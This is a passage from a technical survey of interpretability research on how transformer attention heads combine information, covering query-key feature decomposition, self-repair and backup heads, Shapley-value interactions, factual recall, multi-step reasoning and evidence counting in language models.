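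Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. For each query $q$, they take a key $k^+$ that matches it on that property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping other properties the same as far as possible. They then compute

$$\Delta C \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\, {k^+}^{\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\, {k^-}^{\top}\right]$$

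where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many examples. Each entry of the matrix shows how much more one entry of the query and one entry of the key vary together when the property matches. Influences that are the same in both cases cancel. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that represent the property in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it takes up.

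In small attention heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all the properties. When the head had too little room, it represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them cleanly.

Lee and colleagues used the method to study binding, which is how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. The Lyon prompt requires binding because the model has to connect Anna with Lyon and Ben with Oslo. In their prompts, Lee and colleagues put nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held a given object. Earlier work had suggested that a model can find the box by order, so that the second object goes with the second box, or by the identity of the object.

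In Llama 3.1 8B, nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. In these heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. To test these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of the keys for the correct box and another box. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses both mechanisms, and the same head can combine them.

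The directions also divide each attention score into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the part from order favoured one wrong box and the part from identity favoured another, a mistake that researchers could easily miss if they looked only at the final attention weights. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever set the researchers remove first. The method needs no autoencoder or other training, but it can find only properties that someone thought to look for.

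### Replacing attention layers

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) does for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. It learns many small heads, each writing along a single direction, with only a few active at a time. Luger and colleagues explain that Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, while multi-token transcoders combine the original model's patterns.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and traced a clear circuit for induction. It found little else of interest, which it attributes to the model's limited abilities.

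The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built what it calls complete replacement models, which use Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLPs. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show the information that attention moves and also list, for each Lorsa unit, the features that contributed most to its attention, both singly and in pairs.

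Luger and colleagues point out a weakness in Lorsa's design. A head that copies tokens must be able to pass on many different tokens, each in its own direction. A Lorsa unit writes along only one direction, so Lorsa has to split a single copying behaviour among many units. Like a transcoder, Lorsa may also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's.

### Competition between positions

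Softmax computes each attention weight from the scores at all positions, so explaining one score doesn't explain the weight. If the opening marker in the Lyon example has a score of 6.2 and "Lyon" has a score of 4.0, the marker gets a weight of 0.90 and "Lyon" gets only 0.10. The expansion of the score for "Lyon" doesn't explain that low weight, because it doesn't include the marker's score.

Subtracting one position's QK attribution from another's explains exactly why one got more attention, because the difference between their scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights. But someone has to choose the position to compare with. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at every position, including the negative contributions, but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

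Competition between tokens may also be useful. A head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads do this, because they examined one pair of tokens at a time.

Competition between tokens matters less for some heads. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied six first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. For these heads, the total that softmax divides by was fairly stable, so he estimated it from one sample text and treated it as a constant. Each token's contribution then hardly depends on the others. He could therefore use the model's weights to find neurons that respond to general properties of a text, such as British or American spelling. The approximation was less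 accurate for computer code, and it wouldn't suit heads that focus on a few tokens, such as those that copy names.

### Information from tokens a head ignores

A head can also convey information about a token by not attending to it. Huang and colleagues found an example in a two-layer model they had trained to add three-digit numbers. On one prompt, a first-layer head at the equals sign attended almost entirely to the second number's tens digit, an 8, so its output should contain information about that digit only.

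They used InversionView to generate other inputs that produced nearly the same output from this head. In all of these, one tens digit was 8 and the other was at least 4, although the head had paid almost no attention to the other digit. When the researchers tried smaller digits there, the head's attention pattern and output both changed. Attending only to the 8 therefore indicates that the other digit is large enough for the two to add up to more than ten, which is information the model needs to carry a 1.

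With frozen attention, the ignored digit gets almost no credit. Replacing the digit and recomputing attention can reveal the dependence, but only if the new digit changes the attention pattern. Replacing a 5 with a 1 would change the pattern, but replacing it with a 6 would leave the head's output almost the same.

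## When contributions do not add up

When several sources jointly determine an answer, a list with one score per source leaves out how they combine. For example, whether an addition carries a 1 depends on two digits together. Suppose a prompt has two relevant sentences, A and B, and count the output as 1 if the model answers "Lyon" and 0 otherwise. If the sentences are "Anna lives in the same city as Ben" and "Ben lives in Lyon", the model needs both. If they are "Anna lives in Lyon" and "Anna's home is in Lyon", either is enough.

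| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only one sentence | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both sentences | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two effects | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The leave-one-out effects add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the full prompt's output is 1 in both. The second case also occurs inside attention heads when two positions hold the same information, which is why GIM flattens the softmax.

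### Shapley values and interactions

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with every source and the output with none. Imagine adding the sources to an empty prompt one at a time, in every possible order. A source's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i \;=\; \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

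Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ sources and $v(S)$ is the output when only the sources in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before source $i$.

If the model needs both sentences, whichever comes second raises the output from 0 to 1. If either is enough, whichever comes first does. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 in both cases. These scores don't tell a user whether deleting sentence A would change the answer. The interaction between the two sentences does distinguish the cases:

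$$I_{AB} \;=\; v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

A positive interaction means that the sources do more together than separately, and a negative one means that they partly duplicate each other.

Exact Shapley values require the output for every combination of sources. That takes about a million runs for 20 passages and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of orders, which takes about $n$ runs per order for $n$ sources. Measuring every pair among 20 passages takes only 211 runs, but pairs aren't always enough. If three sentences each say that Anna lives in Lyon, removing any one or two of them doesn't change the output. Every interaction measured by removing a pair from the full prompt is then zero, even though removing all three would lose the answer.

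### Self-repair

Model components can also duplicate each other. When researchers remove a head, later components often partly compensate, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit. Researchers call this self-repair, and *The Hydra Effect* also described it between whole layers.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the causes of self-repair that earlier work proposed. One is that removing a head can reduce the normalisation divisor, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Another is reduced suppression. For example, one head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so this head suppresses "Mary" less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head in a similar way, and concluded that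 self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Removing the backups as well

In July 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much removing heads one at a time misses in the indirect-object circuit. The logit difference between the two names was 2.57 in the intact model. The table shows how much setting heads' outputs to zero reduced it.

| Heads removed | Sum of the falls from removing each head alone | Fall from removing them together |
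|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects roughly add up within each group, so the interaction is mainly between the name movers and the backups. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68. It also raised the total for all other heads by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39.

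The paper also proves that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Suppose the output is

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the name movers are present and $b$ is what the backup supplies. While $q$ is 1, changing $b$ has no effect and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. An irrelevant head with the same activation would give exactly the same measurements. The proposed method therefore compares two states of the model:

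1. Remove each candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output distribution changes.
2. Remove the name movers, then remove each candidate as well and measure the further change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

The difference between a candidate's effects in the two states combines all its interactions with the removed heads. Three name movers give seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one among all four heads. Measuring only the pairs took twice as many runs and identified the known backups almost as well (0.93 compared with 0.94, where 0.5 is chance), so the higher-order interactions evidently mattered little here.

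The result depends on which heads the researchers remove first. Other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave scores of about 0.40. To check whether the backups do some of the repair, the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. With normalisation divisors fixed, the backups kept 81% of their increase in importance, so the normalisation scale explains only a small part of it.

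The method is less convincing as a general tool for finding backups. Its eight highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small included only four of the eight known backups. Across four types of removed heads, the average rank correlation between its scores and the repair each candidate carried out was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads it chose along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads, but removing heads chosen by a variant of AtP\* did about as much damage on average. Users also have to know which heads to remove first.

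### Repair as a standing coupling

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that apparent repair is the release of a coupling that was there all along. The word "backup" suggests a different process, in which a component switches on when another fails.

Joint removals can't show whether one head switches on when another is removed or responds to its output all the time. Suppose head A adds 1 to the answer's score, and head B adds 1 minus 0.7 times A's output. The total is 1.3. Removing A lowers it by only 0.3, because B's contribution rises from 0.3 to 1. Removing B also lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1.3. These falls almost match the 0.28, 0.30 and 1.30 in GPT-2 small, yet B follows the same rule throughout. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to weaken A gradually. A switch would leave B's contribution unchanged until A's output fell below some level,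 while a constant response would raise it in proportion to the drop in A's output.

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a factual statement was true. They paired each true statement with a false version. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the other version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted

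$$E_r(\lambda) \;=\; \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at the halfway point, and $\gamma_r$ is its coupling to the main neurons. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has a coupling of −0.73. For true statements, its fitted contribution is −1.06 in the normal model and −0.33 at the halfway point. It therefore seems to repair 0.73 of the loss, although its contribution still counts against the right verdict.

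Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had couplings reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three values of $\lambda$ predicted 65% to 91% of the variance at two values in between. A curve predicted the responses at those two values better, and the response levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, so the evidence favours a smooth response over an exactly linear one. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the apparent repair in the units checked.

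When the experiment was repeated on two of the name movers in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The head that suppresses the leading token had the strongest coupling, at −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13.

The gradual test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also fits this account. Reducing the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% increased the backups' outputs by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. These even steps suggest that the two groups are always coupled, although averaging over many heads and prompts could hide abrupt switches in individual cases.

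The coupling account has yet to explain head 6 in layer 10. This head had no reliable coupling in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, but in the co-ablation experiment its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were removed. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments changed different sets of heads and measured different quantities.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence that suppressing heads and backups respond to the loss of a retrieval head by different routes. Removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, released almost all of the suppression and increased the backups' contribution. Blocking only the direct connections from retrieval heads to selected later heads still raised the suppressing heads' contribution, but not the backups'. A backup's response may therefore depend on other components between it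 and the retrieval head.

The evidence for the coupling account is also narrow. Apart from the GPT-2 experiment, Ahmad and colleagues used only true-or-false questions with a one-token answer. They chose units whose output vectors favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

### The impossibility theorem

The sentences about Anna showed that two equal Shapley values can describe very different behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to methods that have both completeness (the scores add up to the change from a baseline) and linearity (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores). Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both.

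The theorem also assumes that the possible models form a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the scores can fail to improve on random guessing when used to describe how the model responds near a particular input, identify spurious features, or find a change to the input that would reverse a decision.

The theorem doesn't show that these methods fail on every model or every question. Integrated gradients may work well on a particular network, but completeness and linearity don't guarantee this, so users still have to test the method there.

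Leave-one-out falls outside the theorem because its effects need not add up to any particular total. It also follows the general approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define a specific task and then evaluate the model repeatedly to complete it. They report that this approach can outperform many methods that are more complex. But leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing one source at a time, so it can't show what would happen if both sentences about Lyon disappeared.

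Arora and colleagues argue that Matryoshka attribution, their learned ranking of components, is also exempt from the theorem. Only the order of its scores matters, and adding a constant to every score leaves that order unchanged, so the scores have no fixed total. They also point out that the method trains directly on the task the researcher cares about. This argument is stronger, but it covers only that task. A ranking trained to preserve the right answer may poorly predict the effect of removing a single component.

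### Scoring groups and interactions

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In both Lyon prompts, the pair of sentences would get a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of removing both. But the score is the same whether the model needs both sentences or just one, so it doesn't show how they interact.

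MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give interactions their own scores. They compare the current inputs with random ones and split the output into an average, a part for each input, and a part for each combination of inputs. Suppose the output is the product $xy$, where $x$ averages 2, $y$ averages 3, and the two vary independently. The average output is then 6. If the current values are 4 and 5, the output is 20:

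| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| From $x$ alone | 4 × 3 − 6 | 6 |
| From $y$ alone | 2 × 5 − 6 | 4 |
| Interaction | 20 − 6 − 6 − 4 | 4 |

If the output were $x + y$, the interaction would be zero.

Interactions also matter when one source reverses another's effect. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two sources is present and 0 otherwise. Removing a source then lowers the output if the other is absent and raises it if the other is present. Both Shapley values are 0 even though both sources affect the output, while the interaction is −2.

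With $n$ inputs, the full split has $2^n$ parts, so it is practical only for a few inputs or for low-order interactions. MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing several sources together and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their individual effects, which takes less computation. A mismatch shows that some of the sources interact, but not which ones. If the totals match, there may be no interactions, or they may cancel out. Someone who already has leave-one-out scores for the passages behind an answer therefore needs only one more run, with all the low-scoring passages removed, to check whether those passages matter together.

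## What tracing has shown about how models combine sources

An attention head can combine sources in several ways. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, describe three, based on proofs and on small models they trained themselves:

- The head puts nearly all its attention on the position with the highest score and copies from there.
- The head mixes information from every position into one vector.
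- The head reads fixed positions, such as the first three, whatever tokens they hold.

Heads in trained language models roughly fit these descriptions. GPT-2's name movers attend most to the best match, Gibson's first-layer heads mix large parts of the text, and the earlier head that an induction head relies on reads the preceding position. But even the name movers give much of their attention to other tokens.

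InfoFlow keeps a set $I(t,\ell)$ for each position $t$ and layer $\ell$. It contains the input positions whose content the model could still recover from the vector there. When heads copy from their best matches, the set grows by the rule

$$I(t,\ell+1) \;\subseteq\; I(t,\ell) \,\cup\, \bigcup_{h} I(s_h,\ell)$$

where $s_h$ is the best match for head $h$. In the Lyon example, a head in one layer could copy from "Anna" to "Lyon", which gives the set {Anna, Lyon}. If a head in the next layer copies from "Lyon" to "is", the set at "is" becomes {Anna, Lyon, is}.

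Packing many sources into one vector can take a lot of parameters. If each of $|I|$ sources consists of $d$ numbers and the vector has $E$ entries, the number of parameters needed to pack and unpack them with error $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{\,1-|I|d/E}$. When $|I|d$ is three times $E$, halving the error takes 4 times as many parameters, and when it is five times $E$, 16 times as many. Yu and colleagues also prove that the number of parameters a single head needs to read its second-best match grows exponentially with sequence length. Combining several specific sources therefore calls for several heads or layers.

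Yu and colleagues tested this on a task that adds up $D$ separate maxima, each over all pairs of positions in a sequence of 64. Two-layer models with $D$ heads in each layer had errors of around 0.00001. Removing one head from either layer raised the error to between 0.001 and 0.01. On a task that required comparing three positions at once, models of three sizes all had errors above 0.85, even with only 16 positions. These tasks are artificial, and Yu and colleagues say the relevance of the three forms to real models needs further testing.

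### Words that give information and words that absorb it

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, looked for a general pattern to which words supply information. They measured how far each of 800 words shifted a model's answers to 150 questions, such as whether the word is male or female. They also put each word into the same 128 sentence templates and compared its vectors across the sentences. A word whose vector changes more between sentences has absorbed more from its surroundings.

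Cho and colleagues studied ten models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the Llama model, words with specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, shifted the answers more and changed less between sentences than vaguer words did. The pattern also depends on whether two words fit together. A man's name altered the vector of a following pronoun in ways that affected later answers more when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". Their measure shows how much a word's vector changes, but not whether the model needs that change for a particular prediction.

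### Recalling a fact about a subject

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" names a subject and a relation, but the answer, "Apple", has to come from the model's weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* traced such prompts through GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, and found that the models recall the answer in three steps.

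Early layers first add information about the subject at its last token. When researchers decoded the upper-layer vectors at that token with the output vectors, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation then reaches the last position. Blocking attention from that position to all non-subject tokens lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers.

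Finally, heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the subject's vector. On 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 produced an output that ranked the answer first when decoded alone, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, so the heads do more than pass on the vector's most prominent content. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the OV weights of some head linked the subject to the answer even without the rest of the prompt. Although researchers often treat the MLP layers as the model's memory, the attention weights evidently store some facts too.

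Attention and MLP layers contribute different amounts to factual recall in different models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token. Examining only the MLP layers, which worked for GPT-2, could therefore miss the main source in these models.

### Weak contributions that add up

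The three steps suggest that the model uses the relation to pick out one fact about the subject. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that some heads are less selective. They applied direct logit attribution to Pythia-2.8b and split each head's contribution between the subject tokens and the relation tokens it read. They called a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject was on average more than ten times that from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse was true.

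Suppose these heads make the following contributions to the logits for "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Subject heads raise the scores of both Italy and Rome, and relation heads raise those of both Italy and Spain, so Italy scores highest when their outputs are added. Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which read both the subject and the relation, and MLP layers that raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

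The wrong answers that individual heads support are good evidence for this account. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, a subject head still supports "basketball". Relation heads for capitals support much the same cities whatever the country is. Patching the main relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that their outputs hardly depend on the subject.

Using the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" as the metric hides the relation heads' contribution. These heads add 1.5 to both logits, so they score 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, even though they help to make the answer a country. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the indirect-object circuit leaves out such contributions for the same reason.

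Their prompts were handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. The split by token is also imperfect, because earlier layers may have copied information about the subject to the relation tokens before a head reads them, so part of a "relation" contribution can come from the subject.

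### Questions that need two steps

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six Llama and Pythia models process such questions. They left out questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

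To find where each name appeared, the researchers copied a vector from the question into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. They did this for every layer, looking for the intermediate name at "Imagine" and the final answer at the last token.

| Model and outcome | Found "John Lennon" at "Imagine" | Average first layer | Found "Yoko Ono" at the last token | Average first layer |
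|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, right | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, right | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong | 57% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |

(The names stand for the corresponding entities in each question.)

Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail some two-step questions because they find the intermediate name too late, when the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second step. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later on average when the answer was wrong, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. The right answer was present at the last token in 40% of Llama 3 8B's failures, so some errors must occur after the second step.

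They tested the explanation by moving a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same position and continuing from there, which gives the model more layers to finish. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and the researchers needed to know the answer to pick a pair that worked. The result shows the model often has the necessary information, but 66% is an upper limit on what this repair could achieve.

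The second step also seems to work differently from simple recall in GPT-2. For questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, MLP layers produced an output that ranked the answer first in 68.5% of cases, compared with 28.8% for attention layers. In GPT-2, attention layers did so more often. The models and the questions both differ, so either could explain the contrast.

Newer studies disagree about the order of the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens and found that after layer 5, at the position of the second relation, the probability of the relation word fell and the probability of the final answer rose. This fits a sequence of two steps. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in Llama 3 the final answer was often readable in an earlier layer than the first intermediate name, and that this happened more often in longer chains.

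These results don't show that the model skipped the intermediate step, because a name can be present in a form that the decoding method doesn't detect. The method can also detect a name that plays no part in the answer. Interventions are stronger evidence. In the Dallas example, replacing the Texas features changed which capital Claude 3.5 Haiku named, so that model can use the state as an intermediate step.

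*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-step questions in which the prompt supplies every fact. In seven short sentences, the prompt gives three people's birth years, names one other person born in the same year as each, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. No model reliably did better, with sizes up to 8 billion parameters and training on up to 1 trillion tokens, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers showed a first sign of the ability. A missing stored fact in the late layers can't explain this failure. The heads may have failed to find or pass on the link between two people, but the experiment measured only answers, so it can't identify the cause.

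### Gathering a passage, then choosing one

When the answer is in the prompt, a model has to find the right part and bring it to the last position. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe two kinds of attention heads that do this together. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects each option's content at the line break that follows it. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the last position to these line breaks, mostly the one after the right option, and brings that option's information forward. Earlier researchers had found similar heads in Chinchilla.

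Bick and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those layers. They compared MMLU with benchmarks that score the full text of each answer and so depend less on finding a letter in the prompt.

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Other benchmarks |
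|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing on MMLU gives 25% accuracy, so the model needs both heads. Accuracy fell so far partly because the researchers had already removed every other head in those layers. They also tested the full model by asking it for one value from a list of 20 pairs such as "scallops: 84". Accuracy was 85.6% with all heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads evidently do some of the same work.

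State-space models showed the same two-stage pattern, but they needed more heads for it and picked out the right position less sharply. In Zamba2-7B, which combines state-space layers with a few attention layers, the second stage happens mostly in the attention layers. Disabling nine heads in those layers lowered the model's MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9% but left its score on the other benchmarks at about 70%.

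Gathering isn't always necessary. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on transcripts of speech to children. Every word had one token for descriptions of the scene and a different token for speech, so the model had to learn that the two belong together. They measured surprisal, the negative log-probability of the right spoken word, when the scene description mentioned the same thing. Late in training it was 4.77. Switching off about seven aggregate heads raised it to 5.62, while switching off as many random heads left it at 4.76. Switching off the gather heads did no harm. A single scene word already contained everything needed for the prediction, so there was little to gather. Wu and colleagues also found heads with the aggregate pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images, but didn't test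 them by switching them off.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

The MMLU experiment suggests that finding information in the prompt and recalling stored facts depend partly on different components. The shortened Llama model's score on the knowledge benchmarks fell from about 69% to 39%, but it still did well on MMLU. Removing its retrieval heads then destroyed its MMLU score without affecting its scores on the other benchmarks.

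When a prompt contains a false statement, copying from the prompt and recalling the fact can lead to different answers. Suppose a prompt says that the Colosseum is in Spain and then asks for its country. If contributions add up as they do in Pythia-2.8b, heads that copy from the prompt would support "Spain", subject heads would support "Italy", and the model would choose the country with the larger total. If the copying heads contributed 3.0 to "Spain" and the subject heads contributed 2.0 to "Italy", the model would answer "Spain". Relation heads would support both countries about equally, so they wouldn't affect the outcome.

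In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the output usually followed the prompt rather than the model's memory, and Llama 2 7B lost most of its accuracy when given false information. Training can make models rely more on memory, as fine-tuning did in Trinh and colleagues' study, although the passages there matched what the models had learned.

Neither experiment identifies which heads repeat the falsehood and which retrieve the stored fact. Patching in activations from a prompt that states the true fact should reveal the heads that repeat the falsehood. The heads that retrieve the stored fact may behave the same way under both prompts. If so, only removing them would reveal their role.

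### Weighing many pieces of evidence

Sometimes no single source settles the answer, as when a model has to judge which of two claims more reports support. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, began with a simpler problem. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or 150 Bs and 50 Cs, followed by 50 As. They measured the logit difference between two arbitrary answers, "various" and "successful", neither of which is right. The count effect is the change in this difference when the numbers of Bs and Cs are swapped.

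The researchers searched for small sets of heads that passed two tests. Setting the heads' outputs at the last position to zero should remove the count effect, and replacing those outputs with their averages for the opposite counts should reproduce it.

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Count effect removed | Removed by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 2.0% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 4.3% |
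| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 6.1% |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 86.6% | 6.9% |

A few of the model's 384 heads account for most of the effect. The model's output depends on the order of the symbols as well as their counts. Changing the order while keeping the counts fixed shifted the logit difference by 0.32 to 1.85, compared with 0.24 to 3.18 for the count effects. Which heads matter also depends on the order. When Li and colleagues used eight heads chosen for one order to reproduce the count effect in another, the results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than making no change.

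They then wrote 16 short reports about something with two possible states, such as open or closed. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support "open", and each state word appears equally often, so counting words isn't enough to succeed. The task was to determine whether more reports supported one state than the other, and the model was right 77.2% of the time. Removing eight heads chosen using only symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing eight heads chosen using the written reports lowered it by 15.2 points, and removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. In a larger follow-up, removing heads chosen using symbols lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

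Heads found with artificial symbols therefore matter for ordinary sentences, but they may not weigh evidence. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might only help to write that answer, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. This is more plausible given another of their results, in which heads chosen with "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". At least some of these heads must depend on the words the model is choosing between.

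Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, asked how much each piece of evidence counts towards a decision. Seven recent models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, saw one letter per turn and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. They answered either at once or after writing out their reasoning. For each model, Xue and colleagues fitted

$$y \;=\; b + \sum_{i} w_i\, x_i$$

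where $y$ is the final score difference between the two letters and $x_i$ is 1 if turn $i$ showed one target, −1 if it showed the other and 0 for any other letter. The fit resembles ContextCite's, but it covers many sequences and gives one weight to each position. A model that counts correctly would weight every position equally.

When the models answered immediately, the last few letters had by far the most weight and the middle ones had little. On average, the models gave the right letter slightly less than 50% probability, except when one letter was well ahead. This is consistent with the 77.2% that the much smaller Pythia-410M achieved, because its reports were split 12 to 4, whereas a typical sequence here had 22 of one letter and 18 of the other, with each letter in a separate turn.

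Reasoning improved the answers and made the weights nearly equal. Yet when answering, the heads that Xue and colleagues examined in four of the models still attended mainly to the first and last letters. In the examples of written reasoning that they inspected, the model went back over the letters and wrote down running counts, and the final position then attended partly to those counts. The middle letters reached the answer through the model's own text, a route that an attribution method would miss if it measured only attention from the answer to the original letters.

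Xue and colleagues conclude that reasoning builds a count that the model didn't have before. Alternatively, the model may already have had the count but not used it when answering directly. The written counts favour the first explanation, but they come from selected examples, and attention to a count doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. Changing a written count and having the model answer again would be a more direct test.

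Over ten counting games in one conversation, the models' answers without reasoning got worse and relied even more on the latest letters, although the models were told after each game whether they were right. The models also became more confident.
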